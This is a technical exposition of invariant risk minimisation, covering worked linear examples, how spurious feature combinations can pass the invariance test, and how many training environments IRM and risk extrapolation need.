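One environment is not enough. At s = 10, the ellipse passes through the regression on X1 at (1, 0), on X2 at (0, 20/21) and on both at (1/11, 10/11). With only this environment, IRM would choose the regression on both, since it has the lowest risk.

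Subtracting the equations for two different values of s shows that the bracket must be zero, which leaves v2² = 0 and so v2 = 0. The bracket then reduces to v1² − v1, so v1 is 0 or 1. The only feasible predictors are therefore 0 and X1. Their total risks across s = 10 and s = 20 are 60 and 30, so IRM selects X1, the invariant predictor. With the same two environments and a large γ, DRIG's predictor approached X2.

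Two environments suffice here because of how they differ. To see this, let X1, the noise in Y and the noise in X2 have separate variances a, n and m, and write k for v1 + v2. The condition becomes

a·k(k − 1) + n·v2(v2 − 1) + m·v2² = 0.

The next table gives the lowest-risk feasible predictor for each of four pairs of environments. Except where noted, a = n = 10 and m = 1.

| Difference between the two environments | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 |
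|---|---|---|
| X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10, then 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Only X1 changes, from variance 10 to 20 | 1/11 | 10/11 |
| Only the noise in X2 changes, from variance 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the noise in Y changes, from variance 10 to 20 | −0.11 | 1 |

The second row is reasonable, because the relation between Y and the two inputs is the same in both environments. The last row is more worrying, because its prediction, X2 − 0.11·X1, fails as soon as the equation for X2 changes. In both environments, this prediction has a mean squared error of 1.13 and equals the expected value of Y given the prediction. Further environments that changed only the noise in Y would not rule it out either.

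### How large the penalty must be, and where to start

The IRMv1 solution approaches the IRM solution only as λ goes to infinity, and in this example it converges slowly. The table shows the weights that minimise the IRMv1 objective for s = 10 and s = 20.

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled least squares) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
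| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 14.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The reason is that the two ellipses touch at (1, 0) without crossing, and v2 changes along their common tangent. A predictor with a small weight v2 on X2, and v1 adjusted to match, therefore lies very close to both ellipses. Its penalty is only about 0.8λv2⁴, while it lowers the total risk by about 60v2. The best v2 is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of λ, so reducing it tenfold takes a λ about a thousand times larger. Arjovsky and colleagues use a λ of 100,000 in the short demonstration program they published for a version of this example.

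A large λ makes the other feasible point, zero, more of a problem. The penalty is zero at (0, 0) and at (1, 0), but 125λ halfway between them. A convex function can't be higher between two points than at both of them, so the objective is not convex, even though each environment's risk is. When λ is large, the objective has local minima very close to zero as well as the global minimum near (1, 0). Gradient descent started near zero can settle at one of these local minima, although the risk there is about twice as high. The demonstration program starts with every weight at 1. With more inputs, the ellipsoids can intersect in several disconnected pieces, one of which always contains zero.

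Neural networks show similar behaviour. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) trained networks on Colored MNIST with IRM and a related method of their own, varying when they increased the penalty. Increasing it before the network had learned any predictive features pushed the network toward a constant prediction. They got the best results by waiting for about 100 passes through the data.

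### The 2019 experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the three-variable regression. X1 became a block of ten causes of the target and X2 a block of ten effects, with random weights linking the variables. They drew 1,000 samples from each of three training environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and used the last environment to choose λ.

They made eight variants by combining three choices:

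- The learner saw either the variables themselves or a scrambled version, multiplied by an orthogonal matrix.
- Either there were no hidden variables, or ten hidden variables influenced X1, X2 and the target.
- The changing noise was either in the target or in its effects.

The experiments compared the methods by the squared error of their estimated weights on the causes and by the size of their weights on the effects, which should be zero. IRM had the most accurate weights of both kinds in every variant, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the candidate causes, which gave it small errors on the effects but large ones on the causes. This is unsurprising, since hidden variables, scrambling and changing noise in the target all violate its assumptions.

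Krueger and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven trials per variant. When the changing noise was in the effects, IRM's average squared errors were at most 0.006 for the weights on both causes and effects. When it was in the target, with no hidden variables and no scrambling, they were 0.005 for the causes and 0.10 for the effects. Their own method, which pushes the risks in all environments to be equal, did about as well as IRM in the first case, but in the second its errors were 0.04 for the causes and 19 for the effects. If the target is noisier in one environment, even the correct predictor has a higher risk there, so equal risk is the wrong requirement. IRM requires only that the expected target, given the features the predictor uses, be the same in every environment.

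These conditions favour IRM, because the true relation is linear and, apart from the effect of the hidden variables, the mean of the target given its causes is the same in every environment. Still, three environments were far fewer than the dozen or so that the general theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires for 20 inputs and a featurizer that returns the ten causes. They consider the theorem pessimistic for this reason and suggest that two environments are often enough.

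## How can a spurious feature pass the invariance test?

A weighted sum of spurious features can have the same best weight in every training environment, even if none of the features does on its own. Such a sum satisfies the IRM constraint, which requires only that the best weight be the same across environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show how to construct one when there are no more environments than spurious features (E ≤ d_e) and the environments' spurious means are linearly independent.

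### Constructing the combination

Suppose the featurizer returns the single number p·z_e, where p is a vector of length 1. In environment e, this number has mean p·μ_e in class +1 and variance σ_e², so its best weight is 2p·μ_e/σ_e². The weight is the same everywhere if there is a constant μ̃ such that

p·μ_e = μ̃σ_e² for every training environment e.

Along the direction p, each environment's mean is then proportional to its variance, and the best weight is 2μ̃.

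We can find p by first finding a vector q, of any length, with q·μ_e = σ_e² in every environment. These are E linear equations in d_e unknowns, and they have a solution because the means are linearly independent. Dividing q by its length gives p = q/‖q‖ and μ̃ = 1/‖q‖. If there are several solutions, Rosenfeld and colleagues take the shortest q, which gives the largest μ̃ and so the most informative combination.

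In the running example, the equations are 2q₁ = 1 and 3q₂ = 2. The solution q = (1/2, 2/3) has length 5/6, so p = (0.6, 0.8) and μ̃ = 1.2. The combination 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ has mean 1.2 and variance 1 in environment 1, and mean 2.4 and variance 2 in environment 2. Its best weight is 2.4 in both environments, even though its distribution differs between them.

We can also see this geometrically. The Bayes classifiers of the two environments put weights (4, 0) and (0, 3) on the spurious features, and in each environment the best weight on p·z_e is the projection of that environment's weight vector onto p. Both projections equal 2.4, the distance from zero to the line through the two points, because p is perpendicular to that line. The point on the line nearest to zero is (1.44, 1.92), which gives the weights on z₁ and z₂ in the score 2.4(0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂).

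The featurizer can return z_c alongside the combination. The two are independent given the label, so their log-odds add, and the same classifier, 2z_c + 2.4(0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂), is best in both environments.

| Predictor | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Environment 1 reversed | Environment 2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal invariant predictor | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
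| Spurious combination only | 11.5% | 4.5% | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| z_c and the combination | 5.9% | 2.4% | 61% | 83% |
| Pooled least squares | 3.7% | 4.3% | 67.6% | 74.1% |

*Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses the term "pseudo-invariant features" for combinations like this one.

The construction relies on all spurious features having the same variance within an environment, which makes the equations for q linear. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) extend the result to almost all covariance matrices, again for E ≤ d_e and linearly independent means. They look for a combination whose mean equals its variance in every environment, so that its best weight is always 2. As in the previous section, each environment restricts the possible solutions to an ellipsoid through zero. Using differential topology, they show that, apart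 from exceptional cases, the ellipsoids have an even number of points in common. Zero is one of these points, so there must be at least one other.

### Why IRM selects a spurious solution

IRM minimises training risk among feasible predictors, and the predictor that uses z_c and the combination is feasible and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. This does not depend on the particular numbers, because the predictor makes the best possible use of z_c and an additional informative feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to prove that both its logistic loss and its error rate are lower. The optimal invariant predictor therefore does not solve the IRM problem, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

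The proof does not say which feasible predictor has the lowest risk, but in the running example we can work this out. By the condition in the previous section, a score with weights (a; b, c) is feasible if its variance given the label is twice its mean in class +1:

- a² + b² + c² = 2(a + 2b) in environment 1;
- a² + 2b² + 2c² = 2(a + 3c) in environment 2.

The feasible predictors satisfy two equations in three unknowns and form a closed curve. The one with the lowest average logistic loss has weights of about (2.15; 1.41, 1.82), close to the constructed predictor's (2; 1.44, 1.92). Its error rates are 5.8% and 2.5% in training, and 58% and 80% after a reversal. So in this example, the exact IRM solution is about as vulnerable to a reversal as pooled least squares.

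IRM and ERM give the same predictor in a more symmetric case, the earlier example with E environments and E spurious features of variance 1, where feature i has mean 2 in environment i and mean 0 elsewhere. By symmetry, ERM with logistic loss gives every spurious feature the same weight, 4/E, and gives z_c a weight of 2. The sum of the spurious features has the same distribution in every environment, so this predictor already satisfies the IRM constraint. Adding the constraint, or the IRMv1 penalty at any λ, therefore doesn't change the predictor.

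Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained predictors with IRM in the simulation described earlier, which had six spurious features. With fewer than six environments, all five runs gave results similar to ERM's, both with and without a reversal. With exactly six, IRM occasionally found the invariant solution. They conjecture that with six environments the spurious solution is a single point, which an optimiser can easily miss. It is a single point among featurizers that return z_c unchanged together with one combination of the spurious features, but if the featurizer can return any single number, there is a continuum of spurious solutions, as in the running example.

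High training accuracy can guarantee failure when the means of the spurious features are reversed. Chen and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1, so the invariant features can contribute at most ‖μ_c‖ to the signal m. If the training accuracy is high enough to require a signal of at least 2‖μ_c‖, at least half the signal must come from the spurious features. Reversing the means of those features makes the total signal zero or negative, so the classifier errs at least half the time.

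### Predictors that use only spurious features

One might hope that the IRM solution stays close to the optimal invariant predictor and uses the spurious features only slightly. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a feasible predictor can ignore the invariant features completely and still have a lower training error. Their theorem assumes, as before, that E ≤ d_e and that the spurious means are linearly independent. It concerns the predictor based on p·z_e alone, with weight 2μ̃ and the usual bias β₀ = log[η/(1 − η)]. This predictor has a lower error rate than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

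- σ_eμ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, and
- 2σ_eμ̃‖μ_c‖/σ_c ≥ |β₀|.

The left side of the first condition is the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious combination, and the right side is that of the invariant features. In the running example, the combination's ratio is 1.2 in environment 1 and 1.70 in environment 2, compared with 1 for z_c.

The second condition limits how unbalanced the classes can be. It ensures that the spurious predictor does at least as well on each class separately, but the first condition alone is enough to make its overall error lower, whatever the class proportions. When the first condition holds, adding noise to the spurious combination could make it exactly as informative as the invariant features, and added noise cannot improve the best classifier. For example, suppose 95% of the labels in environment 1 are +1, so that β₀ is 2.94 and the second condition fails (2.4 < 2.94). The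 spurious predictor's error on the common class is 0.76%, slightly higher than the optimal invariant predictor's 0.67%, but its overall error is 3.3%, compared with 4.0%.

How often the first condition holds depends on the geometry of the means. Rosenfeld and colleagues explored this by simulation, drawing a base mean from a standard Gaussian and then each environment's mean around it with variance 4 per feature. All environments had the same variance σ_e². With σ_e² = 1, the signal-to-noise ratio of the spurious combination was close to √(d_e − E). They compared this with √d_c, roughly the expected ratio for the invariant features if their means also come from a standard Gaussian. The spurious predictor had the lower error until the number of environments reached about d_e − σ_e²d_c, which is about 90 for 100 spurious and 10 invariant features of variance 1.

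This happens largely because the environments share a base mean, and the constraint removes only the directions in which they differ. If the real environments were centred on zero, the combination would lose its advantage sooner. The simulation therefore represents cases where a background is associated with the label in roughly the same way across the training environments. It also assumes that the invariant features are individually no more informative than the shared part of the spurious ones.

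### More freedom with fewer environments

When E equals d_e, the equations for q have exactly one solution. Each missing environment leaves another direction in which q can vary. For example, add a third spurious feature to the running example, with the same variance as the other two and mean zero in both environments. The vector q = (1/2, 2/3, t) then satisfies the equations for every t. Setting t = 0 gives the original combination, and t = 1 gives one whose best weight is 1.18 in both environments. The first has lower training risk, because the third feature adds only noise, but both pass the invariance test.

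A featurizer can also return the extra directions as separate outputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues' general construction adds directions perpendicular to all the training means. Features along these directions have mean zero in both classes, so their best weight is zero in every training environment. The featurizer can therefore return d_e + 1 − E independent spurious combinations in addition to z_c. With 100 spurious features and 10 environments, it can return 91 combinations, only one of which needs a non-zero weight.

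Fewer environments also allow a more informative combination of spurious features. With environment 1 alone, every featurizer is feasible and IRM returns the Bayes classifier, which has weight 4 on the first spurious feature. Adding environment 2 reduces the best weight along p to 2.4. In the symmetric example above, the combination has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2/√E, which falls from 2 with one environment to 1 with four and 0.2 with a hundred. Each new environment therefore makes the combination less informative but doesn't necessarily rule it out.

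### The optimal invariant predictor as a stationary point

Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a result that seems to favour IRM, namely that the optimal invariant predictor is a stationary point of its objective. At a stationary point, small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect. The proof uses the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to a parameter, which is

(predicted probability of +1 − 1 if the label is +1, or 0 otherwise) × (derivative of the score).

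The optimal invariant predictor gives the correct probability for every value of z_c, so the first factor averages to zero at each z_c.

They call this result misleading because it does not show that the stationary point is a local minimum, let alone a global one. When E ≤ d_e, the spurious predictor constructed above also satisfies the constraint and has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. An optimiser that reached the optimal invariant predictor might stay there, but that predictor would not minimise the objective.

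The proof also covers less than the statement suggests. The product averages to zero only if the derivative of the score depends on z_c alone. If a change to the featurizer mixes some of z_e into its output, the derivative contains z_e, which is still informative about the label once z_c is known, and the product no longer averages to zero. Some changes must have this effect, because the training risk of a linear predictor is convex in its weights, and if the optimal invariant predictor were stationary under every change to those weights, it would be the ERM solution.

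In the running example, small changes of this kind can also satisfy the IRM constraint. The table lists feasible predictors along the curve from the optimal invariant predictor to the IRM solution.

| Weights on (z_c; z_e) | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Environment 1 reversed | Environment 2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2; 0, 0) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| (2.06; 0.03, 0.02) | 15.2% | 15.2% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
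| (2.73; 1, 1) | 6.2% | 4.5% | 41% | 53% |
| (2.15; 1.41, 1.82) | 5.8% | 2.5% | 58% | 80% |

The average logistic loss falls all the way along this path, so the optimal invariant predictor isn't a local minimum here. An optimiser that starts exactly at that predictor can still move away from it.

### Risk extrapolation and related objectives

Several later methods replace the IRM penalty with another measure of invariance. The best known is risk extrapolation, the method of Krueger and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. Its simpler version minimises

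Σ_e R^e + λ · Var(R¹, …, R^E),

where the second term is the variance of the training risks. The idea is that a predictor that relies on a changing feature will usually do better in some environments than in others. On Colored MNIST, for example, a rule that uses only colour has a different risk in each training environment, so the penalty discourages it.

This penalty also discourages the spurious predictor constructed for IRM in the running example, which errs 5.9% of the time in one environment and 2.4% in the other. But a different combination avoids the penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the variance in the equation for p by the standard deviation:

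p·μ_e = μ̃σ_e for every training environment e.

The signal-to-noise ratio of p·z_e is then μ̃ in every training environment, so its error rate is also the same in each when the classes are balanced. In the running example, p is about (0.73, 0.69) and μ̃ is 1.46. A predictor that uses only this combination has an error rate of 7.3% in both environments, less than half that of the optimal invariant predictor, but its error rate rises to 92.7% after a reversal. If the objective uses error rates as its risks, the variance penalty is zero for both predictors, so the spurious one has the lower objective at every λ. For unbalanced classes, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the same result if μ̃ exceeds r_c + |β₀|/(2r_c), where r_c = ‖μ_c‖/σ_c.

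If all environments have the same spurious variance, the combination that passes the IRM test has the same distribution given the label in every environment. Its logistic risks are therefore equal too, and no new combination is needed. In the symmetric example with E environments, the ERM solution has equal risks, so risk extrapolation returns it for every value of λ. The minimax version of the method also returns it. This version minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative, and when the risks are equal, every such sum equals the common risk.

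Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can identify the causal coefficients in a linear structural equation model. Their theorem requires three environments for each input variable, with an intervention setting that variable to a different value in each. The error of a wrong predictor is a quadratic function of this value, so it can match a given risk at two values but not at three. Nine inputs would require 27 environments, so the theorem is consistent with failures when there are few environments.

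The other variants that Rosenfeld and colleagues discuss have similar problems. Bellot and van der Schaar's penalty is zero whenever the IRM constraint holds, so every spurious predictor that passes the IRM test also passes theirs. Another variant penalises the standard deviation of the risks, which is zero exactly when the variance is zero, so the same predictors pass as with a variance penalty.

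### Features that almost pass

With a finite penalty, a spurious feature only has to pass the test approximately. Suppose a single spurious feature has variance 1 and a mean of 2 in one environment and 2.1 in the other. Its best weights are 4 and 4.2, so the exact IRM constraint rules it out. The score 2z_c + 4.1z_e uses this feature and errs about 1% of the time in training. The best rescaling would shrink the score by 2% in the first environment and enlarge it by 2% in the second. The derivatives in the IRMv1 penalty are only about 0.001, so λ would have to exceed 300,000 for the optimal invariant predictor to have a lower objective. After a reversal of the spurious correlation, the score is wrong more than 90% of the time.

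*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* argues more generally that IRMv1's gradient penalty can be small in every training environment but large in a new one when the training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low training loss.

Zhou and colleagues call near-invariant alternatives of this kind "confusers". For any set of feature combinations, they compare the distribution of the target given those features between environments, and define the invariance gap as the largest average divergence between two environments. The confusers are the sets whose gap is below a small threshold. Many sets can meet this condition when the environments are similar, but only sets close to the true invariant features do when the environments are diverse. To rule out the others, the environments must differ in every direction. In their regression model,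 each spurious feature is a multiple of the target plus noise, and the multiples vary between environments. Even if some multiples vary widely, a combination of features whose overall multiple hardly changes will still look almost invariant.

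## How many environments does invariant risk minimisation need?

In the linear Gaussian model, IRM finds the optimal invariant predictor if there are at least two more environments than spurious features, except in special cases that have probability zero when the means and variances are random. If the spurious variance is the same in every environment, one more environment than spurious features is enough. According to the published theorem, one more is enough even if the variance differs between environments, but a calculation with three environments shows that IRM can fail in that case. As in the previous section, we assume unlimited data from each environment and a perfect optimiser.

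### The original guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first result of this kind, for regression. The target is Y = γ·Z1 + ε, where Z1 contains the invariant features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The learner observes d inputs X, which are a fixed linear mixture of Z1 and other features Z2. A linear map can recover Z1 from X. The correlation between Z2 and the noise may change between environments, so Z2 can be useful in training but unreliable in new environments. Unlike the corresponding theorem for invariant causal prediction, this theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention.

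The theorem is about featurizers of a given rank r, which is the number of linearly independent features they return. If the training environments are diverse enough, a featurizer of rank r that satisfies the IRM constraint in all of them also satisfies it in every other environment. The required diversity, called linear general position of degree r, has two parts:

- there are more than d − r + d/r training environments;
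- for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

To prove this, let v be the weights of the learned predictor on the inputs, and v* the weights that compute γ·Z1. For the classifier to be optimal, the featurizer must map the vector E[XXᵀ]v − E[XY] to zero in each environment. Since Y = v*·X + ε, this vector equals E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε], which has the form in the second condition with x = v − v*. A featurizer of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero. If v differed from v*, the vectors would span more than d − r dimensions, so v must equal v*.

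The term d/r comes from counting equations. For the matrix whose rows are the E vectors to have rank at most d − r, r(E − d + r) independent equations must hold, and x has only d free entries. When E exceeds d − r + d/r, there are more equations than free entries, so the equations have a solution only by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero if the matrices E[XXᵀ] come from any continuous distribution over all possible second-moment matrices.

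| Problem | Inputs d | Rank r | Environments required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten causes and ten effects, featurizer returns the causes | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| The same inputs, featurizer returns a single number | 20 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, featurizer returns the invariant ones | 110 | 10 | 112 |

A featurizer of higher rank r needs fewer environments, but as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, the theorem does not connect r to the IRM objective. IRM minimises risk over featurizers of every rank, and every feasible linear predictor can be written with a featurizer of rank 1, which needs the most environments. After training, a user could calculate the highest rank the predictor allows, which is d minus the number of dimensions its risk gradients span across the training environments, but the theorem does not specify how many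 environments to collect before training.

The theorem also does not cover cases with fewer environments than it requires. In the three-variable regression, it requires four, although two are enough. The requirement also grows with the number of inputs, which for images is far larger than the number of underlying features. If the inputs all lie in a subspace of d − r or fewer dimensions, the second condition cannot hold, so the user would first have to remove the redundant inputs.

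Extra environments help only if they differ in a useful way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they count as one environment. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable produces different distributions, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can create spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find.

### A sharper count for the Gaussian model

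For the Gaussian classification model, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a simpler result with a matching lower bound:

- If E ≤ d_e and the spurious means are linearly independent, some feasible predictor uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. (The previous section constructed one.)
- If E > d_e and the environments satisfy two non-degeneracy conditions, every feasible linear featurizer with a non-zero classifier uses only invariant features.

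They conclude that solving the IRM problem exactly gives the optimal invariant predictor, for both logistic loss and error rate, when the number of environments E exceeds the number of spurious features d_e, and not otherwise. With 10 invariant and 100 spurious features, this would reduce the number of environments required from 112 to 101, however many inputs the learner observes.

The non-degeneracy conditions concern the linear relations between the spurious means. Suppose the mean of environment a is a combination of the others, μ_a = Σ α_i μ_i. The first condition is that the coefficients α_i do not add up to 1. The second is that the ratio

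ρ_a = (σ_a² − Σ α_i σ_i²) / (1 − Σ α_i)

is different for at least two environments.

With two spurious features, the first condition means that no three of the spurious means lie on a line. The condition must refer only to combinations of d_e other means, as it does in the proof. With d_e + 2 or more environments, each mean is a combination of d_e + 1 others with coefficients that add up to 1, so a condition that also excluded these combinations would rule out every such case. Rosenfeld and colleagues state that the environments violating either condition have probability zero under any continuous distribution.

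The proof takes a featurizer that returns Az_c + Bz_e, for matrices A and B, and shows that B must be zero:

1. If β is the best classifier in environment e, then (σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ)β = 2(Aμ_c + Bμ_e). Moving everything that depends on the environment to the left gives σ_e²BBᵀβ − 2Bμ_e = 2Aμ_c − σ_c²AAᵀβ. Call the right-hand side v. It is the same in every environment.
2. With more than d_e environments, at least one mean μ_a is a combination of d_e others. Multiply the equations of those environments by the coefficients α_i and subtract them from the equation for a. The means cancel, which leaves ρ_a BBᵀβ = v.
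3. Neither BBᵀβ nor v depends on the environment. If ρ_a takes two different values, both must therefore be zero.
4. The equation in step 1 then reduces to Bμ_e = 0 for every e. Since the means span all d_e dimensions, B is zero.

### Three environments and two spurious features

Step 3 fails when there are exactly d_e + 1 environments. Their means then satisfy only one linear relation, Σ c_e μ_e = 0, apart from multiples of it. Solving this relation for μ_a gives α_i = −c_i/c_a, and substituting these coefficients into the ratio gives

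ρ_a = Σ c_e σ_e² / Σ c_e,

where both sums run over all the environments, including a. The result is the same whichever mean we solve for, so the second non-degeneracy condition can never hold at E = d_e + 1.

This leaves open whether the conclusion also fails. We can test this by adding a third environment, with spurious mean (1, 1) and variance 1, to the running example. Then μ_3 = μ_1/2 + μ_2/3, and the ratio is (1 − 1/2 − 2/3)/(1 − 5/6) = −1. Solving for μ_1 instead gives μ_1 = 2μ_3 − 2μ_2/3, and the ratio is again −1.

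Suppose a featurizer returns the single number (1 + √3)z_c + z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the spurious features, and this number has weight 1. As before, a score is feasible if its variance given the label is twice its mean in class +1.

| Environment | Mean in class +1 | Variance | Error | Error after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + √3 | 6 + 2√3 | 6.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 4 + √3 | 8 + 2√3 | 4.5% | 53% |
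| 3 | 3 + √3 | 6 + 2√3 | 6.2% | 41% |

The variance is twice the mean in all three rows, so the predictor satisfies the IRM constraint. Its error rate is much lower than the optimal invariant predictor's 15.9%, and its logistic loss is also lower in every environment. IRM therefore ranks it higher, even though there are three environments and only two spurious features.

### Equations and unknowns

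To see when this happens, take any score with weights w_c on the invariant features and w_e on the spurious ones, and balanced classes. The feasibility condition in environment e is

k + 2w_e·μ_e = σ_e²‖w_e‖², where k = 2w_c·μ_c − σ_c²‖w_c‖².

The weights w_e are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² vary. The invariant features enter only through k, so the d_e + 1 unknowns are k and the d_e spurious weights. Each environment contributes one equation. The equations always hold when k and all the spurious weights are zero, as they are for the optimal invariant predictor.

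If w_e is not zero, dividing by ‖w_e‖² gives

σ_e² = h + 2g·μ_e, with g = w_e/‖w_e‖² and h = k/‖w_e‖².

A predictor can therefore keep some spurious weight only if the spurious variance is a linear function of the spurious mean, plus a constant, across the training environments. With d_e + 1 environments there is always such a function, just as there is always a line through two points. In the example, this function is the sum of the two components of the mean, minus 1. The constant h is the ratio ρ_a from the proof.

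If all the variances are equal, the only function that fits is a constant, so g is zero. But no weight vector gives g = 0, so there is no spurious solution and d_e + 1 environments are enough. The second non-degeneracy condition fails in this case too, since every ratio equals the common variance. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

When the variances differ, the spurious solution must also satisfy k ≤ ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c², because no choice of w_c makes k larger. This bound is 1 in the running example. Whether the spurious solution exists therefore depends on the parameter values. The next table keeps the third mean at (1, 1) and varies the third variance.

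| Variance in environment 3 | IRM solution: weights on (z_c; z₁, z₂) | Errors in environments 1, 2 and 3 | Error in environment 1 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.60; 0.49, 0.39) | 9.1%, 8.5%, 9.4% | 27% |
| 1 | (2.73; 1, 1) | 6.2%, 4.5%, 6.2% | 41% |
| 1.15 | (2.23; 1.39, 1.77) | 5.7%, 2.6%, 5.0% | 57% |
| 1.5 | (2; 0, 0) | 15.9% in each | 15.9% |
| 4 | (2; 0, 0) | 15.9% in each | 15.9% |

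IRM fails whenever the third variance is below about 1.19, so the failure does not depend on a particular choice of numbers. Between about 1.19 and 3.42, no feasible predictor uses the spurious features. Above 3.42, some do, but they put negative weights on features positively related to the label and have higher risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

As the third variance falls past 1.19, the weights in the exact IRM solution jump from (2; 0, 0) to about (1; 1.51, 2.18). A small error in estimating this variance could therefore produce a completely different predictor. This conflicts with Arjovsky and colleagues' argument that IRM should tolerate small departures from its assumptions because it is a differentiable function of the environments' covariances.

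Adding a fourth environment with mean (−1, 2) and variance 1 forces the spurious weights to be zero, because the only linear function that fits the first three environments gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0 in the fourth instead of 1. The only feasible predictors left are 2z_c and the constant zero, and IRM chooses 2z_c.

The same reasoning works for any number of spurious features. With d_e + 2 environments, the last variance would have to match the function exactly, which has probability zero if the variances come from a continuous distribution. The table gives the result when the means and variances are otherwise unrelated.

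| Number of environments | Equal spurious variances | Unequal spurious variances |
|---|---|---|
| d_e or fewer | IRM fails | IRM fails |
| d_e + 1 | IRM succeeds | Depends on the values |
| d_e + 2 or more | IRM succeeds | IRM succeeds |

The upper count also holds if the spurious features have different variances and correlated noise within an environment. The term σ_e²‖w_e‖² then becomes w_eᵀΣ_e w_e, where Σ_e is the covariance matrix of the spurious features. Each environment still adds one equation, and there are still d_e + 1 unknowns, so d_e + 2 environments with random parameters leave no spurious solution.

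The correction is small and does not affect the lower bound. Chen and colleagues, who include two of the original theorem's three authors, use that bound when they describe the environment complexity of IRM, the number of environments it needs with unlimited data, as at least the number of spurious features. They consider this prohibitive, since a realistic problem may have many more spurious features than environments, and they propose a method that needs far fewer environments.

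### When the number of environments is misleading

A fourth environment does not always help. If its mean is (2, 2) and its variance is 3, the variance fits the same linear function of the mean as in the first three environments (2 + 2 − 1 = 3), and the spurious predictor with weights (2.73; 1, 1) remains feasible. If the variance is 3.1 instead, the exact constraint rules this predictor out. However, the best rescaling in the fourth environment would shrink the predictor's score by only 1.5%, so λ would have to be very large for the IRMv1 penalty to make a noticeable difference.

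In other cases, two environments are enough for any number of spurious features. Suppose the two environments have spurious means μ and −μ and the same variance. Subtracting one feasibility equation from the other gives w_e·μ = 0, so any remaining spurious weight falls on pure noise and only increases the risk. IRM then returns the optimal invariant predictor. The lower bound does not apply here because it requires linearly independent means. ERM finds the same predictor when it pools equal amounts of data from the two environments, so IRM has no advantage over it in this case.

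Invariant risk minimisation needs so many environments largely because the learner can use any weighted sum of the features. If it observed z_c, z₁ and z₂ separately and could only choose which of them to use, environments 1 and 2 of the running example would be enough, because any subset that includes z₁ or z₂ has different best weights in the two environments. The learner would have to rule out only six such subsets, rather than infinitely many weighted sums.

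Even choosing between subsets of features can require a third environment. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples with two features in which the first feature alone and both features together are each invariant across two environments. The paper's method returns a probability distribution over subsets, and with two environments this distribution has a peak at each of these sets. Adding a third environment leaves one peak. That peak is at the set of both features in one example and at the first feature alone in another, so always choosing the larger or the smaller set would sometimes be wrong.

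Some recent results avoid counting environments and specify what the environments have to reveal. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions for identifying the true invariant set:

- leaving out an invariant feature makes the relation to the target vary between environments;
- adding a spurious feature does so too;
- spurious features cannot exactly compensate for invariant features that have been left out.

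The failure with three environments involves similar compensation. On its own, the sum z₁ + z₂ fails the invariance test, because its best weights are 2, 1.5 and 2 in the three environments. It passes only when the featurizer adds it to z_c in the right proportion and returns the total as one number. If the featurizer returned z_c and the sum separately, the best classifier weights would differ between environments. The predictor keeps the invariant feature but changes its weight from 2 to 2.73, which compensates for the mismatch in the spurious part.

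*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) distinguishes two ways that identifying the direct causes of Y can fail. If one of the paper's assumptions does not hold, an invariant set can omit some of the causes. If another does not hold, an invariant set can include variables that Y influences. Adding environments that address only one of these problems does not solve the other.

### An experiment with six spurious features

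Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their threshold in the simulation described earlier, which had three invariant and six spurious features. They drew the environments' spurious means from a Gaussian distribution whose parameters made the spurious features much more informative than the invariant ones, so IRM could greatly reduce its training risk by using them wherever the constraint allowed.

They trained IRM five times, with the same invariant parameters but new spurious parameters and data each time. IRM behaved like ERM with fewer than six environments and occasionally found the invariant solution with six. With more than six, its accuracy when the spurious means were reversed improved sharply and came close to that of the optimal invariant predictor. The guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues would have required ten environments here (d = 9 and r = 3), so the simpler count was much more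 accurate.

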